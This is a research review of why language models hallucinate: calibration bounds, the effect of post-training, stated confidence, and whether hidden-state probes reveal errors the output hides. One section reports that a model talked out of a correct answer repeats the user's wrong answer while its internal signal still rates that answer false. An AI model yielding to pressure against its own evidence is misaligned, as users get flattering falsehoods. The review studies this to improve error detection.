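Good calibration does not prevent false statements, and for some facts it makes them unavoidable. A perfectly calibrated model that has learned nothing about a person's birthday gives each date a probability of about 1/365, so any date it writes is almost certainly wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

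They derive a general bound by comparing writing with classifying. Let *V* be the set of valid strings and *E* the set of plausible errors. A test mixes training examples, all assumed to be valid, with an equal number of randomly chosen errors, and the task is to sort them. Any language model can serve as the classifier if one accepts the strings to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The bound is:

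error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes an error. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of training text above it.

The classifier can accept errors or reject valid text, and both mistakes lead to errors in what the model writes. Suppose it accepts 10% of the possible errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so they make up at least 10% of the model's output. Suppose it also rejects 10% of the training text. If δ is zero, another 10% of the model's output must fall below the threshold. Each valid string there has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so valid strings make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the output, and the rest of that 10% must be errors. The misclassification rate is therefore 10%, while the error rate is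 at least 20% minus |*V*|/|*E*|. For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is small because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know".

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala had already linked the error rate to how often facts appear in the training data. They considered arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. The share of these facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

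The newer version of this bound subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With a million examples, this term is about 0.12, so the guaranteed error rate falls from 20% to about 8%. With 100 million, the term is only 0.015. The original theorem also needs an assumption about the facts. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the standard version of this assumption treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, and a weaker version lets their probabilities differ by a limited factor. Neither version suits facts that a model can work out from others.

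These bounds apply to models that imitate the distribution of text. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answers from a list of known answers and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never make such errors. The birthday example also shows how a model can give a false answer and still have a signal of correctness. Each date has a low probability, and repeated sampling gives different dates, which both indicate that the answer is a guess.

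### What post-training changes

Much of the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot rewards good responses instead of accurate predictions, which weakens the pressure towards calibration. Suppose one answer has a 0.6 probability of being right and another has 0.4. A model that chooses between them in those proportions is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always chooses the first is right 60% of the time. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the model towards putting all its probability on one answer.

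OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much worse calibration after it. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base Mistral 7B model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that rewards for correct mathematics also worsened calibration. Qwen3-8B's confidence and reasoning accuracy both rose during training, but its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

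Post-training can also make a model more sensitive to wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. The chat version's answers depended more on the phrasing, while the base version was already well calibrated on individual paraphrases.

Some of this damage is easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues raised a chatbot's temperature, dividing its token scores by 2.5 before applying the softmax function. With two options, this turns a confidence of 95% into about 76%. The same value largely fixed calibration on three tests, so the training had exaggerated the probabilities without destroying the information in them. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) instead trained Qwen3-4B to imitate correct examples after its reinforcement learning, and reached an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. The training data covered the same seven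 tasks as the test, so this is weaker evidence about unfamiliar questions.

Most benchmarks add to the problem by giving one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always has the better expected score. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. With a threshold of 0.9, an error loses nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so abstaining is better.

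### Confidence that a model states in words

Companies often keep token probabilities private, and users mostly see only what a chatbot writes, so many recent studies ask models to state their confidence as a number. The results vary widely between models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly every answer a confidence of 90 to 100%. Those answers averaged about 98% confidence but were right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard version of the task and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident but still had the best Brier score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated.

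A model's stated probabilities can be informative even on very hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its advance estimates predicted which ones it would settle with an AUROC of 0.714. This is respectable because the selection had already excluded the conjectures the model considered hopeless, which are usually the easiest to rank.

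Training may also teach models to sound confident for reasons unrelated to correctness. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites work by Leng and colleagues in which the reward models used in training often gave confident responses higher scores whether or not they were right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which chat models were more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when a user supplied the same answer.

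In the experiment mentioned earlier from Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, stated confidence predicted a model's later choice to answer or abstain better than it predicted correctness. In four models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the probabilities of the option letters. These results alone don't show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness, because a model might state a single noisy estimate of correctness and abstain whenever that estimate is low.

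To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the letter probabilities could predict. Across eight combinations of model and question set, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to include a tendency to answer rather than abstain that has little to do with whether the answer is right.

In reasoning models, stated confidence still predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, but in four of seven cases it predicted correctness better than the token probabilities did. Once a model has written a long argument, the argument largely determines the final answer, and the uncertainty lies in the earlier steps, so the probability of the last token is a poor measure of confidence. This limits how far the good results for base models apply to current systems.

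### Signals that come apart in a conversation

*Not One Belief* is a sharper test because it tracks several confidence signals while a user tries to change the model's answer. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions. The user then asked again, agreed with the answer, or challenged it and proposed either a wrong answer or the right one. The study recorded the model's stated confidence, the average likelihood of the answer's tokens, P(True), and the output of a linear probe trained on the first answers and then left unchanged.

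No wrong answer became right when the user merely asked again. Even so, stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average, likelihood rose by 0.14, the probe's output rose by 0.15, and P(True) barely changed. Likelihood rose because an answer that already appears in the conversation is easy to predict. The next table shows what happened when the user argued for a wrong answer.

| Signal | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
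|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Likelihood of the answer | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Likelihood, the probe and P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones equally well before the user challenged the model. Afterwards, only P(True) still did so as well as before. When the user had talked the model out of a right answer, P(True) was on average 0.85 lower for the new, wrong answer than for the original. The model repeated the user's answer but gave a high probability to "false" when asked about it.

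The fall in P(True) cannot be fully explained by the new answer contradicting the model's first one, because P(True) rose by 0.15 when the user supplied the right answer and the model switched to it. These results are good evidence that a model can compute something about correctness that the likelihood of its answer does not reflect. P(True) is itself an output probability that the network calculates from hidden states, so the information must be present in those states once the model is prompted for it. The results do not show whether it is also present while the model is writing the wrong answer.

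The probe did not reveal it in this experiment. Its output rose by 0.38 on wrong answers that the model kept when asked again, and by 0.32 on questions absent from its training. The probe seemed to follow whichever answer the model kept. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3-8B but did not hold on new questions in four other models. The comparison of ECE and AUROC covers only Qwen2.5-7B and one kind of challenge, so the exact ranking of the signals may differ for other models or challenges. In four more models, simply asking again also left P(True) within 0.03 of its earlier value, while likelihood rose in three of them.

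## Whether hidden states reveal errors that the output does not

After a user talked Qwen2.5-7B into a wrong answer, P(True) still indicated that the answer was wrong, but the answer's likelihood no longer did. Some researchers make the stronger claim that hidden states contain information about a model's errors that is missing from all of its outputs. They often describe this as models knowing more than they say.

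To test this, researchers need to compare a probe with both the best available output measure and the visible features of the text, using the same answers. If wrong answers are usually short, for example, a probe can detect them by their length, which is visible in the text. Early studies favoured probes. In later studies with stronger comparisons, the advantage usually shrank to a few percentage points, although at least one large gap is still hard to explain away.

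### When a probe and an answer disagree

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared two ways of getting answers from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The first was to compare the model's probabilities for the possible answers, and the second was to train a linear probe on the last hidden state to recognise correct question-answer pairs. In their example, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, while the probe gives "yes" only a 0.1 chance of being correct.

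The table shows accuracy in per cent on yes-no questions (BoolQ), science questions with two options (SciQ) and true-or-false claims (CREAK). The last column gives the accuracy of a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities, and a dash means that averaging did not help.

| Questions | Model | Model's answer | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT-2 XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
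| SciQ | GPT-2 XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT-2 XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in every comparison, but by a wide margin only on CREAK, where those answers were close to chance. Liu and colleagues then sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the model each were. If models regularly encoded the right answer but gave another, the probe would often be confidently right while the model was confidently wrong. This was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. In most other disagreements, at least one of the two had low confidence. The probes were much better calibrated than the answers on BoolQ and CREAK, and the researchers attribute most of the probes' success to calibration.

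The combined scores on SciQ also count against a simple picture of hidden knowledge, since the output must contain something that the probe missed. Labelled training examples gave the probe another advantage over the unmodified model. When the researchers trained GPT-2 XL itself on correct answers, its accuracy exceeded the probe's by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but was 1.7 points lower on BoolQ. This shows how much labels can improve accuracy, though training changes the whole network and so may add knowledge as well as bring it out.

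### Probes on the tokens of the answer

A probe's success also depends on which token it reads. If a model is asked for Australia's capital and replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland", only "Canberra" answers the question, and a probe at the end of the sentence may mostly pick up the remark about location. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues found that information about correctness is concentrated in the tokens that state the answer. Probes that read those tokens detected errors better than token probabilities or P(True) did.

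However, the probes usually transferred only between tasks that needed a similar skill, such as recalling facts. Even where a probe seemed to transfer, it rarely beat the token probabilities, which need no training. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness instead of a universal one.

They also sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose among them. The probe sometimes picked the right answer even when the model nearly always produced the same wrong one. This is the result most often cited as evidence of hidden knowledge. It is better evidence than error detection alone because all the candidates answer the same question.

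### Right answers that the model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition. They measure a model's knowledge of a fact by how well some score ranks right answers above wrong ones:

*K* = (right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right-wrong pairs)

If a question has two right answers ("Paris" and "the city of Paris") and three wrong ones, there are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. A score that ranks the right answer higher in five of those pairs has *K* = 5/6, or about 0.83. The model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its hidden states has a clearly higher average *K* than every score computed from its output probabilities.

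The study tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers collected the model's most likely answer and 1,000 sampled ones, and added the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model judged which answers were right. The output scores were the answer's likelihood, its length-adjusted likelihood, and P(True). The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden states.

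The probe ranked answers better than all three output scores in every model. On average, its *K* was 40% higher than the best output score's (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's sampled answers were wrong. Most surprisingly, in 9% of the questions the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it. When Gekhman and colleagues had the probe choose from the sampled answers, accuracy rose by 12% in relative terms over the model's most likely answer. They estimate that accuracy would rise by a further 40% if the model sampled the answers that the probe would choose.

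Because *K* compares answers to the same question, the probe cannot succeed by recognising easy questions. A tendency to call everything true doesn't matter either, since it leaves the order of the candidates unchanged. But the probe, unlike the output scores, was trained on labelled answers. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible output score, while an experiment can test only a few.

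*K* applies to questions with right and wrong answers, but numerical estimates give similar results. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model fitted to hidden states and a few dozen known values often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's text did, especially for less common statistics. Labels can help by correcting the scale of the estimates, but the advantage also appeared when the researchers had no labels for the statistic in question and transferred what they had learned from other statistics.

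### A fairer choice of output measure

The size of a gap can depend heavily on how researchers score the output. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported some of the largest gains in this literature. They used fifty labelled questions to compute the difference between the mean hidden states for right and wrong answers, then chose the option whose hidden state lay furthest along this direction. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions with four options, accuracy in five models rose from 35–48% to 45–80%. On TruthfulQA, it rose from 29–40% to 72–81%.

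The lower figures come from what *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) calls cloze scoring. This method appends each option to the question separately and compares the options' log-probabilities, so the prompt never includes the alternatives. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. Cloze scoring has the problem of competing wordings that Holtzman and colleagues described. Their correction uses only output probabilities, and its accuracy gain for GPT-3 on OpenBookQA was as large as many of these gains on ARC-Challenge.

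Armstrong and colleagues compared the direction with cloze scoring but not with lettered scoring, in which the prompt lists all the options. The models might have chosen many of the right answers with lettered scoring, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from knowledge that the output didn't reveal.

The gains on TruthfulQA may also come from style, because its right answers often deny a false assumption in the question, and fifty examples could be enough to learn that pattern. A direction fitted to ARC-Challenge raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 52 for one fitted to TruthfulQA, and a general signal of correctness should have transferred better. The ARC-Challenge direction also didn't help on free-form trivia, where using it to choose among five answers the model had written gave 35.3% accuracy. The model's most likely answer was right slightly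 more often, at 36.0%, and a perfect choice among the five would have reached 46.7%.

P(True) can be a weak baseline too if the software reads the probability at the wrong position. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined a widely available implementation that records the probability of "True" at a point where the model would write something else. On all 500 MMLU exam questions tested, Qwen3-14B's most likely token at that point was an answer letter. For Qwen3-4B, the resulting AUROC was 0.42 on MMLU and 0.19 on trivia, both worse than chance. Moving the choice to a point where the model does write one of the two labels raised the average AUROC on MMLU by 0.129. A probe that beat the faulty version by that much would therefore not show that hidden states reveal errors the output does not.

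Researchers can also add hidden states to a good set of output measures and see how much better they predict errors. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) did this for a Qwen and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, it rose by only 0.002 and 0.004, even though the probe alone did better on that task. For Qwen, knowing which identifier the answer named was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.98, so hidden states could add little. A probe's score on its own is therefore a poor measure of how much new information it provides.

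For small models, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved the prediction of correctness over features of the prompt by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. The paper argues that a small improvement is to be expected because a model doesn't have to represent whether its answer is true. By contrast, a model that refuses a question has to compute that decision, so its hidden states must contain it.

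### Ten features that anyone can see

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compared hidden-state probes with features of the visible text. They had small models write the conclusion of a logical argument, then used each method to predict whether the conclusion was correct. The text baseline used ten features, including the answer's length, format and whether it seemed complete. In a 4-billion-parameter model, this baseline reached an AUROC of 0.947 under a strict definition of correctness and 0.970 under a lenient one, while the probes reached 0.818 and 0.837. Combining the two gave no improvement. The errors were easy to see in the text because the models usually failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions.

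The labels also mattered. When Villuri and colleagues labelled answers by how many keywords they shared with the right conclusion, 15.7% counted as correct. Two language models acting as judges accepted only 5.5% under the strict definition. Keyword overlap depends partly on an answer's length and wording, so a probe can predict this label by detecting those features instead of correctness. The effect also carried over to new arguments, which researchers often take as evidence of a real signal.

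The hidden states may still have contained information about correctness, but these results mean that free-form writing is a poor place to look for it, because the text of an answer already reveals too much about whether the answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues therefore switched to a task with one-word answers. The model read some premises and a proposed conclusion, then replied "YES" or "NO" to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning.

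Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe, tested on argument structures absent from its training, reached an AUROC of 0.964. This looks like a perfect example of hidden knowledge. But the model's scores for the two words told a different story. Let the margin be the score for "YES" minus the score for "NO":

*m* = *z*(YES) − *z*(NO)

The model answers "YES" whenever the margin *m* is above zero. Suppose *m* is about 5 for valid conclusions and 4 for invalid ones. The model would answer "YES" to everything, but a threshold of 4.5 would separate the two groups. In Qwen3-0.6B, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but the margins still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. Most of what the probe found was therefore already in the output.

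| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.848 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.942 |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Fitting one number raised the smallest model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly by moving the average margin to zero while largely preserving the order. The 8B model had a different problem. It used neither word in 113 of its 1,200 replies.

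Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three situations. If both rank answers well but the replies are poor, the threshold is wrong. If only the probe does well, the information is hidden from the output. If neither does, there is no signal that either could detect. The hidden information accounted for 0.076 of AUROC in the smallest model and about 0.01 in the two larger ones, a small but probably real effect. The probe was right on 63% of 82 conclusions that the 4B model misjudged.

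Some of the probe's success also came from plausibility rather than logic. A probe given only the conclusion still scored 0.817, because adding a "not" often makes a sentence sound odd. When the two versions of a conclusion used the same words but swapped the roles of two parties, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so it must have been using the argument in those cases.

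To remove plausibility altogether, the researchers gave the model a list of moves on a grid and asked whether an ant would end at a given position. On paths of two or three steps, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a larger gap than in any of the logic tests. On longer paths, both were close to chance. The gap may therefore be largest when a model has only partly worked out the answer.

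A misplaced threshold could also explain some of the older results. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J both scored exactly 61.8% on BoolQ, as they would if they gave nearly every question the same answer. On CREAK, their accuracy was near chance and they were poorly calibrated. Liu and colleagues tried other prompt formats and found no striking changes, but they did not report how well the models' probabilities ranked true claims above false ones.

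### Errors that look like recall

Even a good probe may miss an important class of errors, those based on strong associations. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, whether or not its answer is true. A model that has often read about Barack Obama and Chicago can use that association to say correctly that Obama studied there, or wrongly that he was born there. But if it completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", it may have nothing to recall and be guessing.

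To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 openings of this sort. They then blocked attention from the subject's name to the tokens after it and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They called an error associated if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did. LLaMA produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

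Existing detection methods separated LLaMA's unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. After refusal training, a model refused 82% of the questions behind unassociated errors but only 33% of those behind associated ones.

An overall score can hide this failure. Associated errors make up 16% of LLaMA's mistakes, so if a detector had an AUROC of 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.60 on associated ones, its combined AUROC would be 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.60, or about 0.85, which looks respectable. Associated errors are also more common for well-known subjects. They made up about 1% of errors on subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views, compared with 29% on those with the most. Detectors would therefore miss a larger share of errors for users who ask mainly about well-known subjects.

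Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap is partly a result of their labelling. They selected associated errors based on how the model used the subject's name, and correct answers usually depend on the name too. But changing the hidden states directly, without changing attention, also affected correct answers and associated errors in much the same way.

It is less clear that the models had better information to reveal. If a model has stored only the wrong city, no probe can read the right one from it. The study shows that detectors respond to recall, but a test of hidden knowledge would also have to check whether the model ranks the correct city highly under some score, as Gekhman and colleagues did for their questions.

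### Two answers to one question

A detector can also do well by learning which questions are hard. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. In standard tests, probes on the model's own hidden states did no better than probes on other models' hidden states. The researchers suggest this is because models tend to get the same questions right. A signal found equally in other models' hidden states cannot be information that only the model itself has about its errors.

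Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as the explanation for a detector's success. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly nine times out of ten and a hard one once out of ten. A detector gives every answer to the easy question the same high score and every answer to the hard one the same low score. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.90 over all twenty answers but 0.50, or chance, within each question.

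Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. A looped model runs the same layers several times on each token. Ouro-RLTT runs its 48 layers four times, and Kirin read hidden states from all four passes. The questions gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

Kirin's earlier tests used the text up to just before the line with the final answer. An audit found that 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. The new test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded any text in which a detector found a stated answer. Length had helped on grade-school mathematics problems, where three measures of length alone gave an AUROC of 0.687, but it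 could not help in the new test because every excerpt had the same length.

The table shows how the result depends on what the hidden states are compared with. Token confidence is the average and minimum log-probability of the 48 tokens. The question features include the number of steps in the proof, the length of the prompt and which option is correct.

| Questions | Baseline | AUROC of baseline | With hidden states | Gain |
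|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.243 |
| Second set | Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 |
| Second set | Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 |

Including the question features removed two thirds of the gain on the second set, and the 95% interval for the remaining gain was −0.006 to 0.109. Information about the question, without the hidden states, predicted correctness about as well as the probe alone.

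The probe could still often tell right from wrong answers to the same question, which question features cannot do. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64 to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. So the signal reflected more than question difficulty, at least on this task.

The signal may also have been visible in the text, though. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens reached 75% on these pairs, and a fine-tuned text classifier reached 72%. Most of the signal also seems to reflect how quickly the model committed to an answer. In 78% of a larger set of pairs, the model committed to the wrong answer sooner than to the right one. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others. It may have been detecting early commitment, which a reader could notice too.

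Kirin could not confirm the result elsewhere. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on the mathematics problems and 57% on another version of Ouro, and both intervals included chance. About nine in ten of the answers these models completed were correct, so few questions had both a right and a wrong answer to compare.

### Which gaps are left

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they use "know" in different senses. In an obvious sense, a model that answers "YES" to every conclusion has more knowledge than its answers show. Anyone with access to its token scores can recover most of that knowledge, though a user who sees only the text cannot. Such knowledge is therefore weak evidence that hidden states carry a separate signal of correctness.

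Weak scoring of outputs may explain much of the advantage hidden states show on multiple-choice questions, and keyword-based labels can create a false advantage. Neither explanation fits the results of Gekhman and colleagues well, because they compared answers to the same question, used three output scores and had a language model judge correctness by meaning. The gap they found between hidden states and output scores is the best evidence that models have knowledge missing from their output scores as well as from the answers users see.

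The main reason for doubt is that the probe was trained on labelled answers. A fairer test would fit an output measure to the same answers and labels, combining each answer's likelihood, its length, how often the model samples it and a carefully checked P(True). If the probe still ranked right answers much higher than this measure did, the case for hidden knowledge would be strong. The test should include both Gemma and Llama, since the gap was 57% in one and 14% in the other, which suggests that how a model turns its knowledge into words matters as much as what it has stored.

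## Flagging errors while the model is writing

A hidden-state signal can be useful even if some output measure contains the same information, because reading it takes very little computation. Semantic entropy usually requires generating about ten extra answers to judge one, and checking every claim on the web takes many searches. A probe uses hidden states the model has already computed. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), three detectors took 1.6 to 6.7 milliseconds to score a single answer that Llama-2-7B had taken about 4.3 seconds to write. Token probabilities take just as little computation, so a probe also has to be more accurate than they are. How accurate it needs to be depends on how often the model is wrong and on what happens after a warning.

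### A detector from end to end

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a detector for hallucinated (invented) names, dates and citations in long answers. They chose these items, which they call entities, because each occupies specific tokens. A detector can score a name as soon as the model writes it, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

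To get labelled examples, the researchers first asked several models for detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the entities in each answer, searched the web, and labelled each one as supported, unsupported or impossible to settle. The researchers counted the last two as invented. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers planted mistakes in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 81% of the mistakes but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Some of the probe's apparent false alarms may therefore be real errors that the labels missed.

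The probe reads the hidden state of every token at a layer 95% of the way through the network and turns it into a probability. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because the evidence is often in only one of them. In "born in 2002", for instance, "02" may be the only wrong part. The training loss reflects this:

L = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × entity loss

The token loss compares every token's probability with its label, while the entity loss uses only the highest probability in each entity. Suppose the probe gives the three tokens of an invented date probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The average token loss is (2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11) / 3 = 1.34, but the entity loss is only 0.11 because it uses only the 0.9. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first learns from all the tokens and then increasingly from the highest-probability token in each entity.

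In a second version, the researchers also trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the language model. The table shows AUROCs for both versions and for the best of three output measures (perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy).

| Text | Model | Best output measure | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
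| Long factual answers | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| Long medical answers | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Short trivia answers | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| Short trivia answers | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |

The probes have a clear lead on long answers, including medical ones, which were absent from their training. Part of this lead may come from their labelled training data. On short answers from the 8B model, plain token entropy beats the linear probe. Probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones, however many examples were used.

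Adapters change the language model, so they can change what it writes. Obeso and colleagues reduced this side effect by penalising differences from the original model's next-token probabilities. On the 8B model, the AUROC was still 0.89 with almost no change in those probabilities.

A probe trained on one model also worked when that model read answers written by another, and its performance usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. A small open model could therefore check the text of a closed one. The result also suggests that most of the signal is available to models other than the one that wrote the text.

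Other detectors read fewer tokens. Probes work best on the tokens that state the answer, but *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that finding those tokens normally requires knowing the right answer. Its detector reads the end of the first sentence instead, because models tend to state their answer early. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that hidden-state probes score lower when they judge each token to locate an error than when they judge a whole response.

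### False alarms and what to do about them

A developer needs a threshold to turn the detector's scores into warnings. They can set one by running the detector on claims known to be true and picking the score that only 10% of them exceed. At that threshold, Obeso and colleagues' best probes caught about 70% of the invented entities in long answers.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims and 50 are false. A detector with these rates catches 35 of the false claims and misses 15. It also flags 95 of the 950 true ones. Of the 130 warnings, only 35 are correct, so the precision is 27%. In general, if a share *b* of claims is false, the detector catches a share *r* of the false ones and flags a share *f* of the true ones, then:

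precision = *b r* / (*b r* + (1 − *b*) *f*)

The same detector looks very different on text with more errors or fewer.

| False claims per 1,000 | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 99 | 7% |
| 50 | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 200 | 140 | 80 | 64% |
| 500 | 350 | 50 | 88% |

Better models make fewer errors, so a detector has to improve along with them to keep the same precision. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, a detector that catches 35 of them must flag no more than 35 true claims (3.7%) to reach 50% precision.

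Published precision figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of 85% for a probe that caught 56% of invented claims in long answers by Gemma 3 12B. The prompts encourage the model to give many details, so errors are probably common. If 30% of the claims were false, the probe must have flagged about 4% of the true ones. If only 5% were false and the probe flagged the same percentages of true and false claims, its precision would be about 41%.

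Whether 27% is good enough depends on how the system uses the warnings. If each warning triggers a web search, the system checks 130 claims instead of 1,000 and still finds 70% of the errors. The 870 unflagged claims contain 15 errors, a rate of 1.7%, compared with 5% across all 1,000 claims. If the system shows the warnings to users, nearly three out of four will be wrong, and users may learn to ignore them.

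A false alarm does the most harm when the system responds by refusing to answer. In an answer with 60 true claims, a detector with a 10% chance of flagging each claim would raise about six false alarms. If the alarms were independent, the chance of none would be 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%, so a system that withheld the whole answer after any alarm would almost never answer.

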